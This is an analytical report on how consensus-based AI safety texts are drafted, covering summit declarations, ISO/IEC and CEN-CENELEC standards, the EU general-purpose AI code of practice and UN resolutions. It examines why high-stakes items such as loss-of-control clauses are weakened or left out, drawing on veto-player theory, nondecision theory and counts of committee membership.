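# What consensus-based AI safety standards leave out, and why contentious items disappear

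## How consensus texts on AI are written, and how an item can drop out

Consensus-based AI safety standards are texts about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) that their drafters want nearly every party involved to accept. The term covers technical standards as well as declarations that governments issue at AI summits, joint pledges by AI companies, the European Union's code of practice for developers, treaties and United Nations resolutions. Most of these texts are not directly binding, but they matter partly because later rule-makers borrow from them. For example, the EU code built on promises that companies had made at the summits, according to Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

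A consensus text needs wide acceptance, so if an important party cannot accept a passage, the drafters may weaken or drop it. Some critics think the gravest risks are the most likely to be dropped. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes one such critic, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Brakel complained that people at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that these risks never reached the official outcome. Loss of control means AI systems acting outside human direction in ways people cannot readily stop or correct. Judging Brakel's complaint requires knowing who writes these texts and who can block them.

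### Five kinds of text

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. No permanent organisation runs them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 briefing, found that after New Delhi host governments still drove the agenda and the secretariat was still ad hoc. A declaration has no legal force, and each government decides for itself whether to endorse it, so a declaration can still be issued if some refuse. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that China signed at Bletchley, did not sign the Seoul Declaration, and signed again in Paris. At New Delhi, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States and China.

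Technical standards come from a slower and far more regulated process. The two main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Under their shared rules (ISO/IEC, 2026), a proposal becomes a project only if two-thirds of the voting committee members approve it and at least four or five of them promise to provide experts. Those experts write the first drafts in a working group. National bodies appoint them, but most act in a personal capacity. The draft then goes to the full committee and finally to a vote of all the national bodies. The published standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Under EU law, a company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is presumed to comply with the law in question.

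A company pledge is a list of promises that firms make together, usually organised by a government. At Seoul, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers promised to write and apply safety frameworks to keep the risks of their frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) tolerable. In the pledge that the Indian government announced in New Delhi, companies agreed instead to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. A pledge needs agreement only from the firms that sign it, and no regulator enforces it.

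The EU's code of practice is harder to classify. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models, but legislators added that category late and left the duties vague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they turned to a code because formal standardisation could not fill the gap in time. According to the European Commission, thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rights holders and member states. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties are binding, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the code. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that doesn't sign must prove compliance by other means and may face more requests for information and for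 access to its models. A signatory may also opt out of a chapter, losing the code's benefits for that part of the law, or withdraw from the code entirely.

States write treaties and UN resolutions. One member state normally drafts a General Assembly resolution as its "sponsor", and other delegations negotiate the wording. The finished resolution is a recommendation, but a treaty binds the states that ratify it, so governments have a stronger reason to fight over each clause of a treaty. A state that loses those arguments can still decline to ratify.

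### Three decision rules

"Consensus" has a technical meaning in standards work. ISO/IEC define it as general agreement with "the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Under a note to the definition, consensus need not imply unanimity. Electropedia's *consensus* (2013), an entry in the IEC's dictionary, has the same wording. The internet-standards engineer Mark Nottingham has pointed out that EU standardisation law follows the definition almost word for word.

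Under the ISO/IEC rules, the committee's leadership decides whether opposition is "sustained" and whether it comes from an "important" part of the interests concerned. An objector has to state the objection at a minuted meeting and maintain it. If the leaders conclude that it does not come from an important part of those interests, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed; the rules describe sustained opposition as "not akin to a right to veto". The objector may appeal.

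Later ballots depend on vote counts rather than this judgement. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from active committee members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. If thirty countries vote, all of them active members, it takes eight votes against to stop the draft. Abstentions do not count, and neither does a "no" without technical comments. One country cannot block an international standard by its vote alone, but it may well win changes from leaders who would rather not go into a ballot with an objection unresolved.

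The UN has a stricter rule for consensus. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the General Assembly reaches consensus when it adopts a text without a vote, so if 192 states agree but one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. Roughly 80 per cent of its resolutions are adopted by consensus. The unanimity is limited, because a state may let a text through while disliking parts of it and then explain its reservations. Still, the United Nations' *Action Phase* describes a preference for consensus so strong that each delegation can have what amounts to a veto, which many use to extract concessions. Each delegation is therefore a potential veto player, meaning a party whose refusal is enough to block a text or a passage in it. This is the starting point for the view that agreement sinks to what the least willing party will accept.

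The veto is weaker where the rules allow voting. A delegation that holds out too long may provoke the majority into calling a vote, and the majority then has no reason to keep the compromises it offered. Other delegations could lose the concessions they won, so they also press the holdout to agree. A holdout faces less risk in bodies that never vote.

The EU code followed neither rule. Its chairs and vice-chairs, appointed by the Commission's AI Office, drafted the text. The European Commission set out at the start that participants could comment in meetings or, within two weeks, in writing. The chairs decided what to do with the comments. Chairs with this power can keep a passage that a large company strongly opposes, and the company's leverage is that it can decline to sign the finished code. *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* (Zenner and Kutterer, 2024) called the chairs "de facto pen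 holders" before they were named. It also predicted that companies would dominate the drafting, because only they were invited to additional workshops. However, under the EU AI Act's *Article 56*, the Commission could impose its own common rules if the code came too late or proved inadequate, so a company that tried to escape the duties by wrecking the code would have been taking a risk.

### Seven ways for an item to disappear

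An item can be "left out" of a text in several ways, some harder to spot than others. The table shows seven things that could happen to this invented clause in a draft: "Developers will not release a model that can guide a novice in making a nerve agent."

| Way | What happens | The invented clause afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Drafters remove a passage that an earlier draft contained. | The next draft has no such clause. |
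| Softening | Drafters keep the passage but weaken its verb or its conditions. | "Developers note the importance of caution before releasing" such a model. |
| Renaming | A vaguer or milder term takes the place of the specific one. | "Developers will not release a model with serious quality problems." |
| Demotion | The item moves from a compulsory list to an optional one, or to an annex. | The clause turns up in an annex of suggested good practice. |
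| Delegation | The requirement stays, but each signatory sets its content. | "Developers will not release a model that exceeds their own limit for chemical risk." |
| Scope exclusion | A separate clause puts a whole field outside the text. | The clause survives, and a new article exempts models for the armed forces. |
| Non-decision | Nobody ever proposes the item. | A delegation that wants the clause expects to lose and never writes it down. |

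Someone who searches the final text for "chemical" will find the delegated version and may conclude that the text covers the risk. The same search won't find the renamed version, although a committee might later read "serious quality problems" broadly enough to include nerve agents. Scope exclusion is also easy to overlook, because the wording of the clause hasn't changed. The effects differ too, since a clause in an annex can return to the main text at the next revision, and a delegated limit may be strict if the company that sets it is cautious.

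Unlike the other ways an item can drop out, non-decision doesn't require an opponent, because a rule can be enough to stop the item. Under the ISO/IEC procedure, a topic that most members would welcome still doesn't proceed if too few of them will send experts to work on it.

### Which risks have the highest stakes

The texts share no definition of the gravest risks, so this report uses its own to compare what they keep and lose. It defines highest-stakes risks as misuse that could kill very large numbers of people, above all with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and strategic uses of AI that could lead to either, such as a government putting an AI system in charge of launching nuclear weapons. A risk belongs in this group because of how severe its worst case is, whatever its probability, so people who think loss of control very unlikely can still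 accept the definition.

"Systemic risk" in the AI Act is a related but different idea. The Act uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and it presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Because the definition depends on what a model can do, it may include harms that fall well short of mass death.

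Some critics reject this ranking. They consider large-scale violations of rights, such as mass surveillance or discrimination in public services, equally grave, and can add that these harms are already happening. Civil society groups have pressed for rights to have a larger place at the summits. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, for example, calls for the road to the 2027 summit in Geneva to be "open, inclusive, and rights-focused". The dispute affects how one judges a text. If drafters keep a clause on biological weapons but drop one on discrimination, they have kept the gravest issue under the original ranking but only half of the gravest issues under the critics' view.

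### What a drafting history can prove

The best evidence that an item dropped out is an earlier draft that contains it. Comparing two dated versions shows that a change occurred and roughly when, which narrows down who was taking part at the time. The amount of such evidence varies considerably. The EU code is unusually well documented. The European Commission published successive drafts and reports that the chairs received 354 written comments on the first one alone. ISO and IEC committees must respond to every comment they receive, but the compiled comments go only to committee members. UN negotiators often settle the wording of a proposal before anyone formally submits it, and until it is submitted, the proposal has "no formal existence", according to the United Nations.

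Summit drafts mostly reach outsiders by accident or by leak. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a good example of what these drafts show. It is a version of the New Delhi text, marked restricted, that the Council's secretariat sent to member states on 10 February 2026, eight days before the summit dates on its cover. It still lists the endorsing countries as "A", "B" and "C". The cover note describes the text as revised, so at least one earlier version existed, but it does not explain any revision or attribute one to a country.

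That silence is typical and may have an innocent explanation, since drafters routinely shorten texts and merge overlapping clauses. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the EU code's third draft as having "a more streamlined structure", and a passage missing from such a draft may have been moved or may have been cut after a dispute. It is usually impossible to tell which from the wording alone. Evidence about motives usually comes from participants, and those who talk are disproportionately the ones who lost. They may be right about what was removed but wrong about why, or they may not mention what they got in exchange. Accounts from two sides with opposed interests are therefore much stronger evidence than several accounts from one side.

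Non-decisions, in which an item is never raised, are the hardest to detect because there is no draft to compare. The closest substitute is to look for items that a government or company pressed for in one forum but never raised in another where they belonged. Someone probably judged those items hopeless there, but the evidence is weak because the party may simply have changed its priorities. Any count of deletions therefore understates what consensus drafting keeps out, by an amount that can't be determined from the drafts.

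## The view that agreement sinks to what the least willing party accepts

The political scientist Arild Underdal stated this view precisely in 1980, in a study of how states managed the fisheries of the north-east Atlantic. He argued that when states can act together only if all the significant parties agree, and they judge each measure "only on its own merits", they will adopt nothing beyond "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". This is known as the law of the least ambitious program. Others call the outcome the lowest common denominator, and *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) quotes a German general's version, "the slowest ship sets the pace of the entire convoy".

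Underdal derived the law by assuming that international decisions need the consent of every state they apply to, that states choose by comparing the consequences they expect from each option, and that each state counts only its own gains and losses. If drafters propose a strict rule, some state will expect to lose by it and will refuse. The drafters then weaken the rule until nobody refuses, so the last state to object in effect sets the rule's strength.

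He thought arguments, payments and political pressure could all shift reluctant states, but that the international system usually put the burden of proof on whoever wanted a new rule. In 1998 he also narrowed the law, arguing that only a "pivotal" party, one that the agreement cannot do without, has a veto in practice. Even a superpower isn't always pivotal. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which came into force although the United States had repudiated it. With AI, which states are pivotal depends on the clause. A promise to fund AI training in poorer countries can go ahead without most of the states that might object, whereas a limit on frontier models has little effect unless it covers the countries where developers build them.

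### Why more veto players leave less room

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) worked out how the number of veto players and the distance between them affect the chances of policy change. His examples came mostly from national politics, where a president or a second chamber can stop a law. Each player has a preferred policy and will accept any proposal closer to it than the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that can beat the status quo its "winset".

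The strictness of a rule can be placed on a line from 0 (no rule) to 10 (very strict). A government that wants 2 prefers anything between 0 and 4 to having no rule, because 4 is as far from 2 as 0 is. A government that wants 10 prefers anything on the line to 0. The two can therefore agree on any rule weaker than 4. If a third government, which wants 1, also gets a veto, the limit falls from 4 to 2. If the newcomer wanted 6 instead, the limit would stay at 4, because it would accept everything the other two could agree on. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing players "absorb" it. So a summit with 88 endorsers narrows the range of possible agreements, compared with a summit of 20, only if one of the extra 68 is more reluctant than all of the first 20. This becomes more likely as the number of endorsers grows.

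On the same line, the least willing party doesn't necessarily get what it wants. Slapin's *Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (2007) models a bargain in which the keener state makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the example, the government that wants 10 would propose a rule just under 4, and the government that wanted 2 would accept it. The reluctant government limits how strict the rule can be, but the rule can still be almost twice as strict as it would like. The outcome depends heavily on who writes the offer, a main theme of the rival view that omissions follow from who drafts and who attends.

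Tsebelis offers European integration as evidence. Until 1987, under an informal agreement, any government could block legislation in the Council of Ministers. The Single European Act then introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the member states completed the single market within five years. The new voting rule was probably not the only cause, because the political will that produced the Act would also have helped to pass the laws.

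### Why an omission is hard to repair

Leaving an item out of one version of a text matters more if it is hard to put back in later versions. Scharpf (1988), in *The Joint-Decision Trap*, asked why European governments kept common policies that had plainly gone wrong. He attributed this to central decisions that depended directly on the member governments and required their unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement. If states fail to agree while founding a common system, each goes its own way. Once the system exists, the existing policy continues when they fail to agree, so a single government that likes the policy can keep it in place.

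Scharpf's main European example was farm policy. Governments guaranteed farmers high prices, farmers produced huge surpluses, and the public paid through both shop prices and taxes. West Germany had insisted on the high prices, but by the time it understood the expense, it needed every other government's consent to change the policy. Scharpf later pointed out in *Community and Autonomy* that he had written the article in 1983 and 1984, before the single-market programme. Governments did escape the trap on the single market, by changing the voting rule.

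The trap can protect strong rules as well as weak ones, which Hovi and Sprinz count among the limits of Underdal's law. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq. Lifting them later required nine votes and no veto, so the permanent member that most supported the sanctions could keep them in place. Similarly, Britain and other governments failed to curb the European Court of Justice in 1996–97 because they could not get unanimous support.

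Technical standards work like this in a milder form, because the old edition stands until a committee agrees on a new one. This makes a strong clause in the first edition fairly safe and a missing one hard to add. Summit declarations lack this protection because each host produces a new text. Participants must agree again to any phrase kept from the last declaration, which matters for what happened in Paris and New Delhi.

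### Why high stakes do not protect an item

One might expect delegates to hold on to the clauses that deal with the gravest dangers. Under unanimity, it isn't enough that most of them want to. Suppose that a clause would prevent a loss of size L to each party. Party i thinks that without the clause the loss would happen with probability p_i, and complying with the clause would cost it c_i. The clause survives only if, for every party i,

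p_i × L − c_i ≥ 0

The size of the loss is only one of the three quantities, and the party with the lowest result sets the level of agreement. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Clause | Party | Its estimate of the probability | Expected benefit | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme risk (loss of 1,000) | A | 5% | 50 | 10 | +40 |
| Extreme risk (loss of 1,000) | B | 0.1% | 1 | 10 | −9 |
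| Moderate harm (loss of 50) | A | 50% | 25 | 5 | +20 |
| Moderate harm (loss of 50) | B | 50% | 25 | 5 | +20 |

B refuses the clause on extreme risk, so the parties drop it and keep the clause on moderate harm. If they used the average of their estimates, 2.55 per cent, each would expect to gain 15.5 from the extreme-risk clause, and they would keep both. B would also accept the clause if the extreme loss were 10,000. But the loss here is only 20 times the moderate one, and B thinks it 500 times less likely.

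The clause can survive if A compensates B. A expects to gain 40 and B expects to lose 9, a joint surplus of 31, so any payment between 9 and 40 leaves both at least as well off as before. If A pays 20, for instance, A still gains 20 and B gains 11.

The figure of 31 adds A's and B's valuations, which rest on probabilities that cannot both be right. If A is right, the clause is worth 40 to each of them, or 80 in all. If B is right, each loses 9. The 31 measures what the two would be content to share, and the moderate clause is worth more by that measure, at 40. So the illustration shows that unanimity can remove a clause that one party values very highly, but not that removing it was a mistake.

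### Why extreme AI risk may be unusually divisive

A's estimate is 50 times B's, and real gaps can be wider. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, put it at 0.12 per cent, about 170 times lower.

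AI researchers also disagree with one another. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) draws on a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, the same as party A's, but the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. Anyone who answers 0 has no reason to give up anything to prevent such an outcome, however bad it would be. These are the views of individuals, and governments rarely reveal what estimate, if any, they base a negotiating position on. But when researchers' estimates vary this much, a delegation can find a respected expert to support almost any figure it prefers.

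The parties also cannot settle the matter before the text is due. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and that people mean different things by "doom". Someone who thinks a hiring system discriminates can count its decisions, but a delegate worried about loss of control has to extrapolate from incidents that fell far short of catastrophe. A sceptic can reject that extrapolation without disputing the facts.

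The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months to spring 2026. That finding concerns impact in general rather than catastrophe, and a rise on both sides need not narrow the gap. Such a rise could still change an outcome, because party B drops its objection as soon as its own estimate reaches 1 per cent, however worried A has become.

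The parties also disagree because the costs fall on a few leading states and firms. A country without a frontier developer would lose almost nothing from a rule against releasing models above some level of capability, while a country whose companies lead the field would lose a great deal. In the example, A and B had equal costs of 10. If B hosted the leading developers and stood to lose 100, it would agree only if it believed the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent.

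AI's military value also makes governments less willing to accept limits. A government that expects AI to help it win wars may think a limit would benefit its rival, particularly if it cannot check whether the rival complies. Underdal assumed that states do not care how well others do. Because military rivals do care, his law may even overestimate how much they will agree to.

Some extreme risks are less divisive than others, though. Hardly any government wants private individuals to be able to make nerve agents, and a rule against helping them do so barely limits a state's own military. Loss of control and strategic military uses of AI look much harder to agree on.

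### Ways round a reluctant party

Majority voting is an obvious remedy, and Hovi and Sprinz stress that many international bodies allow it, but the figures they reproduce on environmental agreements suggest that states often prefer not to use it. Unanimity or consensus made up 47 per cent of the formal decision rules and 79 per cent of the rules used in practice. Maggi and Morelli (2003) offer a reason. No outside authority can force a sovereign state to follow a vote it has lost, so a voting system has to be one that members will obey voluntarily. In their model, unanimity is the best system under a wide range of conditions. An outvoted government could, for example, let its AI developers carry on as before.

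Hovi and Sprinz also show that the order of proposals can matter. Suppose two states both prefer either of two reforms to no reform, but one wants the strong version and the other the weak one. If they vote on the strong version first, the state that wants the weak one vetoes it, knowing that the other will then accept the weak one. If they vote on the weak version first, the state that wants the strong one can veto it and get the strong one. A drafter could exploit this by making the strong text the last proposal considered before time runs out. This fails against a party like B, which would rather have no clause at all.

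Side payments can secure consent, as A's payment did in the example. Tsebelis (2002) expressly excludes such cases from his theory in *Veto Players*. Hovi and Sprinz describe an indirect version from the 1980s, when Britain was resisting a European directive on pollution from large combustion plants. Other governments compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated, and it gave way. AI negotiators might use funding or access to models in a similar way, but a technical committee has nothing like that to offer.

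Payment also encourages parties to exaggerate their reluctance. If B privately put the probability at 2 per cent, it would gain 10 from the clause and accept it without payment, but it would gain more by claiming 0.1 per cent and waiting for an offer. Scharpf thought that such bluffing mattered little among European governments because their interests were easy to see, but a government's private estimate of AI risk is harder to observe.

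Negotiators can avoid payments by linking issues. In the example, B loses 9 on the extreme risk and gains 20 on the moderate harm, so if A offers the two clauses only as a package, B gains 11 overall by accepting. On Scharpf's account, West Germany accepted the farm policy this way, in exchange for a common market that favoured its industrial exports. The package works only if B believes that A would rather have no text than a text without the extreme-risk clause. B has reason to doubt this, because A would be giving up a gain of 20, and a summit host that has publicly promised a declaration is even less likely to walk away. B can also use linkage to remove a clause, by offering A something A wants more than the clause.

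The other parties can also threaten to go ahead without the hold-out. Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, calls the ability to do so "go-it-alone power". Drawing on the origins of European monetary union and the North American trade agreement NAFTA, he argues that some states join arrangements that leave them worse off than before, because the others would carry on without them. According to Slapin, the British prime minister Margaret Thatcher accepted majority voting on the internal market in the Single European Act after France and Germany threatened to leave Britain out of the treaty. Slapin concludes that a veto gives a reluctant state power only if the others badly want that state inside or cannot exclude it.

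That threat looks weaker for extreme AI risk. A government that stays out of an AI declaration loses little, and if it hosts a frontier developer, the others have excluded the party whose conduct matters most. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, holds that halting the race would require coordination among "all relevant companies and governments". If so, any one of them could prevent a halt by refusing to take part.

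*In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002), a study of world trade talks, found that members formally decided by consensus, but powerful states closed negotiating rounds with pressure unrelated to the rules. The results could leave other members worse off. A small state's objection to an AI clause may likewise have no effect. The trade finding contradicts the law as Underdal first stated it, but fits his later version, in which only pivotal parties have a veto.

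Non-binding texts are the hardest case for this view. If signing has no consequences, even B should accept a strong sentence, and there are precedents. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although their estimates of that risk surely differed. In the 2015 Paris climate agreement, states set an ambitious limit on global warming without legally committing to the emission cuts needed to meet it.

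But making a text non-binding lowers its benefits as well as its costs. If the clause in the example had a tenth of the force, B would expect a benefit of 0.1 for a cost of 1 and would still refuse. B would change its mind only if the cost fell much faster than the benefit. The cost may not fall that fast, because governments consider how others might later use the words. Rule-makers may borrow them, as happened with the EU code, and campaigners can quote a declaration back at any government that signed it. By contrast, the people who signed the 2023 statement weren't committing a country to anything, and the statement proposed no particular measure. This reply is plausible, but it relies on costs that are hard to observe, and a defender of the view could use them to explain almost any deletion.

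### What a drafting history should show

If the view is right, an item should weaken or vanish after a party whose agreement the others need sees the draft and objects. Any new wording should be close to the strongest version that party would accept. Deletion need not be the usual result, because softening an item, delegating it or excluding some cases from its scope also reduces the burden on the objector.

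If this view is right, whether a clause disappears should depend more on disagreement and cost than on the severity of the risk. Clauses on loss of control should be more likely to disappear than clauses on helping terrorists make chemical weapons, even though both concern the highest-stakes risks. A clause that would be expensive for leading developers should be likely to disappear even if the harm it addresses is modest. The same clause should be more likely to survive in a group that leaves out the most reluctant state. Where strong wording survives a pivotal party's objection, the record should contain some sign of a payment, a package deal, a credible threat, or a procedure that let the drafters overrule the objector, as the chairs of the EU code could.

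A non-decision is weak evidence for or against the view. Stronger evidence against it would be an item that disappeared even though every pivotal party was still willing to accept it. The view would also be weakened if non-binding declarations lost more contentious items than legally binding texts. A declaration commits its signatories to less, so it should keep at least as many of these items, unless its drafters face a veto that the drafters of the binding text do not.

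## The view that omissions follow from who drafts and who attends

Underdal's law applies to proposals that somebody has made. On the rival view, many omissions happen earlier, because a host picks the topics, a few people write the first draft, and those who would have raised a missing item are absent. In the example of parties A and B, each stood to gain 20 from the clause on moderate harm. If none of the drafters has dealt with that harm, the clause can be missing even though both parties would have signed it.

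### Power over what gets proposed

Political scientists used to judge who ran an American town by noting who won its public disputes. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, objected that this method overlooks people who can stop a dispute from starting. They used "nondecision-making" to mean limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. It differs from deciding not to act, because the question never comes up.

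Their example is Springdale, a small town that other researchers had studied. Its school administrators had serious complaints but never raised them, so nobody ruled against them. The administrators knew that rural values prevailed, that few of the town's leaders were professionals, and that the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote.

The example is less clear-cut than it looks, because the administrators kept quiet expecting to lose, and a defender of the least-willing-party view could call their silence an unrecorded veto. Supporting the rival view requires cases in which nobody would have refused. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, complained that the concept fails to distinguish silence that somebody covertly brings about from silence that comes from a system's general bias. The criticism is fair, and it matters in practice because a lobbyist who keeps an item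 off an agenda and an airfare that its advocate can't afford may lead to the same text but call for different remedies.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated another objection, that nobody can observe an event that didn't happen. They replied that a researcher can observe the grievance, and also the rules and customs that stop it from becoming an issue. European standards work has an example of such a rule. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standards for the AI Act through a joint committee called JTC 21. In September 2025 their technical board postponed every new proposal that was not directly linked to the European Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The board accepted that the market needed some of these proposals, but a group with a new topic outside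 the request still could not get it registered, however few members would have objected.

### Why early arrivals do well

In their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied private rule-making, including the work of ISO and IEC. They argued that firms compete over the content of standards, and that engineers on a committee do not simply find the best technical answer. If a firm's existing practice becomes the standard, the firm carries on as before while its rivals pay to change. Firms need expertise and money to compete, but Büthe and Mattli found that the winners also heard about a project early and could present a united position through their national standards body. This favoured European firms, whose countries each had one well-organised national body. American firms had to work through many competing organisations and often learned of a draft too late to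 change much.

In AI, American multinationals seem to have overcome this handicap by joining the European national bodies. A company can join the national body of every country where it has a branch, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. One anonymous expert recalled hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments.

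A firm can also gain by writing the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in the work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so companies that already have an internal policy can "set the frame".

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, shows that early drafters can set the starting point but a public authority with a power of review can still reject the result. A Microsoft employee edited the standard. It treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. An expert active in both committees said that nobody had challenged this at the international level until Europeans tried to use the standard for their law. The wider meaning of risk was therefore left out without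 anyone having rejected it. JTC 21's arguments over the standard then delayed its work on quality management by more than a year, and the European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for that part of the Act.

### Who is in the room

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members, and its code of conduct bars participants from revealing who else took part, so researchers have had to count participants in other ways.

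| Body | How the count was made | Result |
|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, January 2025 | Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others from posts and speaker profiles | 143 people: 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society |
| JTC 21, 2025 | The committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire; the European Commission reported the result in February 2026 | Civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half |
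| French national committee | Corporate Europe Observatory classified the members | More than half from industry, 18% academics and researchers, 4% from civil society |
| British national committee | As above | Over half from industry, one in five academics, 2 of 89 from civil society |
| Dutch national committee | As above | 30 of 52 from industry |

The apparent contradiction between the two counts of JTC 21 may come mostly from how they treat consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory found 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies in a sample of 143. If only these two groups count as industry, 45 per cent of the sample comes from outside industry. If consultants count as independents, the figure rises to 62 per cent. The Commission does not say how the questionnaire classified consultants or how many members answered. It is also unclear which treatment is right, because consultants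 do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

Both counts have other weaknesses. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the LinkedIn search missed at least a quarter of it. Consultants, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to advertise their place on such a committee, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias. The full questionnaire results are on an internal platform. ETUC promised in September 2025 to summarise them in the next issue of the newsletter, but the November issue had no summary.

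The national committees deserve more attention than either figure because their delegations vote on the drafts, while the four organisations that the EU funds to represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment do not. The counts of committee participants are also more reliable, because these countries are among the few that publish who takes part. But even a reliable count of seats may not measure influence. An official on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work in practice and that at most five write the standards.

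These figures don't show whether any participants focus on the highest-stakes risks. Most of the civil-society groups that ETUC listed as attending JTC 21's November 2025 meeting represent consumers, workers, small firms, children or equality bodies. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, took part through national delegations. Doubling civil society's share might add many advocates for rights without adding anyone who works on extreme risks.

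### Closed workshops and absent countries

The EU code of practice drew many more participants, but model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, where they could tell them privately what they would and wouldn't sign. Corporate Europe Observatory objected to these workshops.

By the third draft, which made risks to fundamental rights optional, civil-society groups were alarmed. In CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a 2025 letter to the Commission, the signatories feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Such pressure reflects companies' reluctance to sign as much as unequal access, so the letter supports both views.

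Another passage in the letter fits the rival view better. One argument for the third draft was that many companies already used similar safety frameworks. The signatories replied that all but one of the company frameworks cited in its support failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse content. Drafters who model a code on companies' existing documents may reproduce the gaps in them without any company having to object. These frameworks were mainly about extreme risks, so the fact that companies had written them first probably helped keep the gravest risks in the code.

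Governments can also exclude people from drafting. In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the states negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention had moved the drafting into a group open only to prospective parties. The United States had asked for this because it did not want its positions known outside governments. Civil-society observers could still attend the plenary sessions, but not the meetings where negotiators worked on the wording. A state whose participation the others badly want can evidently use its leverage to influence who attends before it uses it to influence the text. It is harder to show that excluding observers changed the outcome, because the states might have agreed to the same exemptions in front of them.

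According to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a 2024 UN report found that 118 countries, a majority of UN members, took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives, and that only seven took part in all of them. The report covered seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Council of Europe drafting group and the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. One of the seven was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 countries could have taken part in all of them. This does not affect the figure of 118, but that figure predates both the New Delhi declaration and the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all 193 member states. Endorsing a finished text still gives a country much less influence than helping to choose its topics.

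### Agendas, lobbying and cost

Critics often describe all of this as capture by industry, but at least three different influences are involved.

The government hosting a summit acts first. It chooses the themes and commissions the first draft, so it can leave out a subject without anyone's permission. The French hosts of the Paris summit set their priorities before other delegations had a text to dispute. A host may be responding to companies at home, but it may equally want to attract investment, please voters or distinguish its summit from the last one.

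Lobbying requires someone to want a particular result and work for it. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that many stakeholders prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. Companies have also sought goodwill. Microsoft co-hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Microsoft employees also regularly head at least three national delegations. The rules require them to follow the position agreed in their own country, but they have more freedom over tone and timing. One expert said that a delegate could abstain "in a way that gets everyone else to object".

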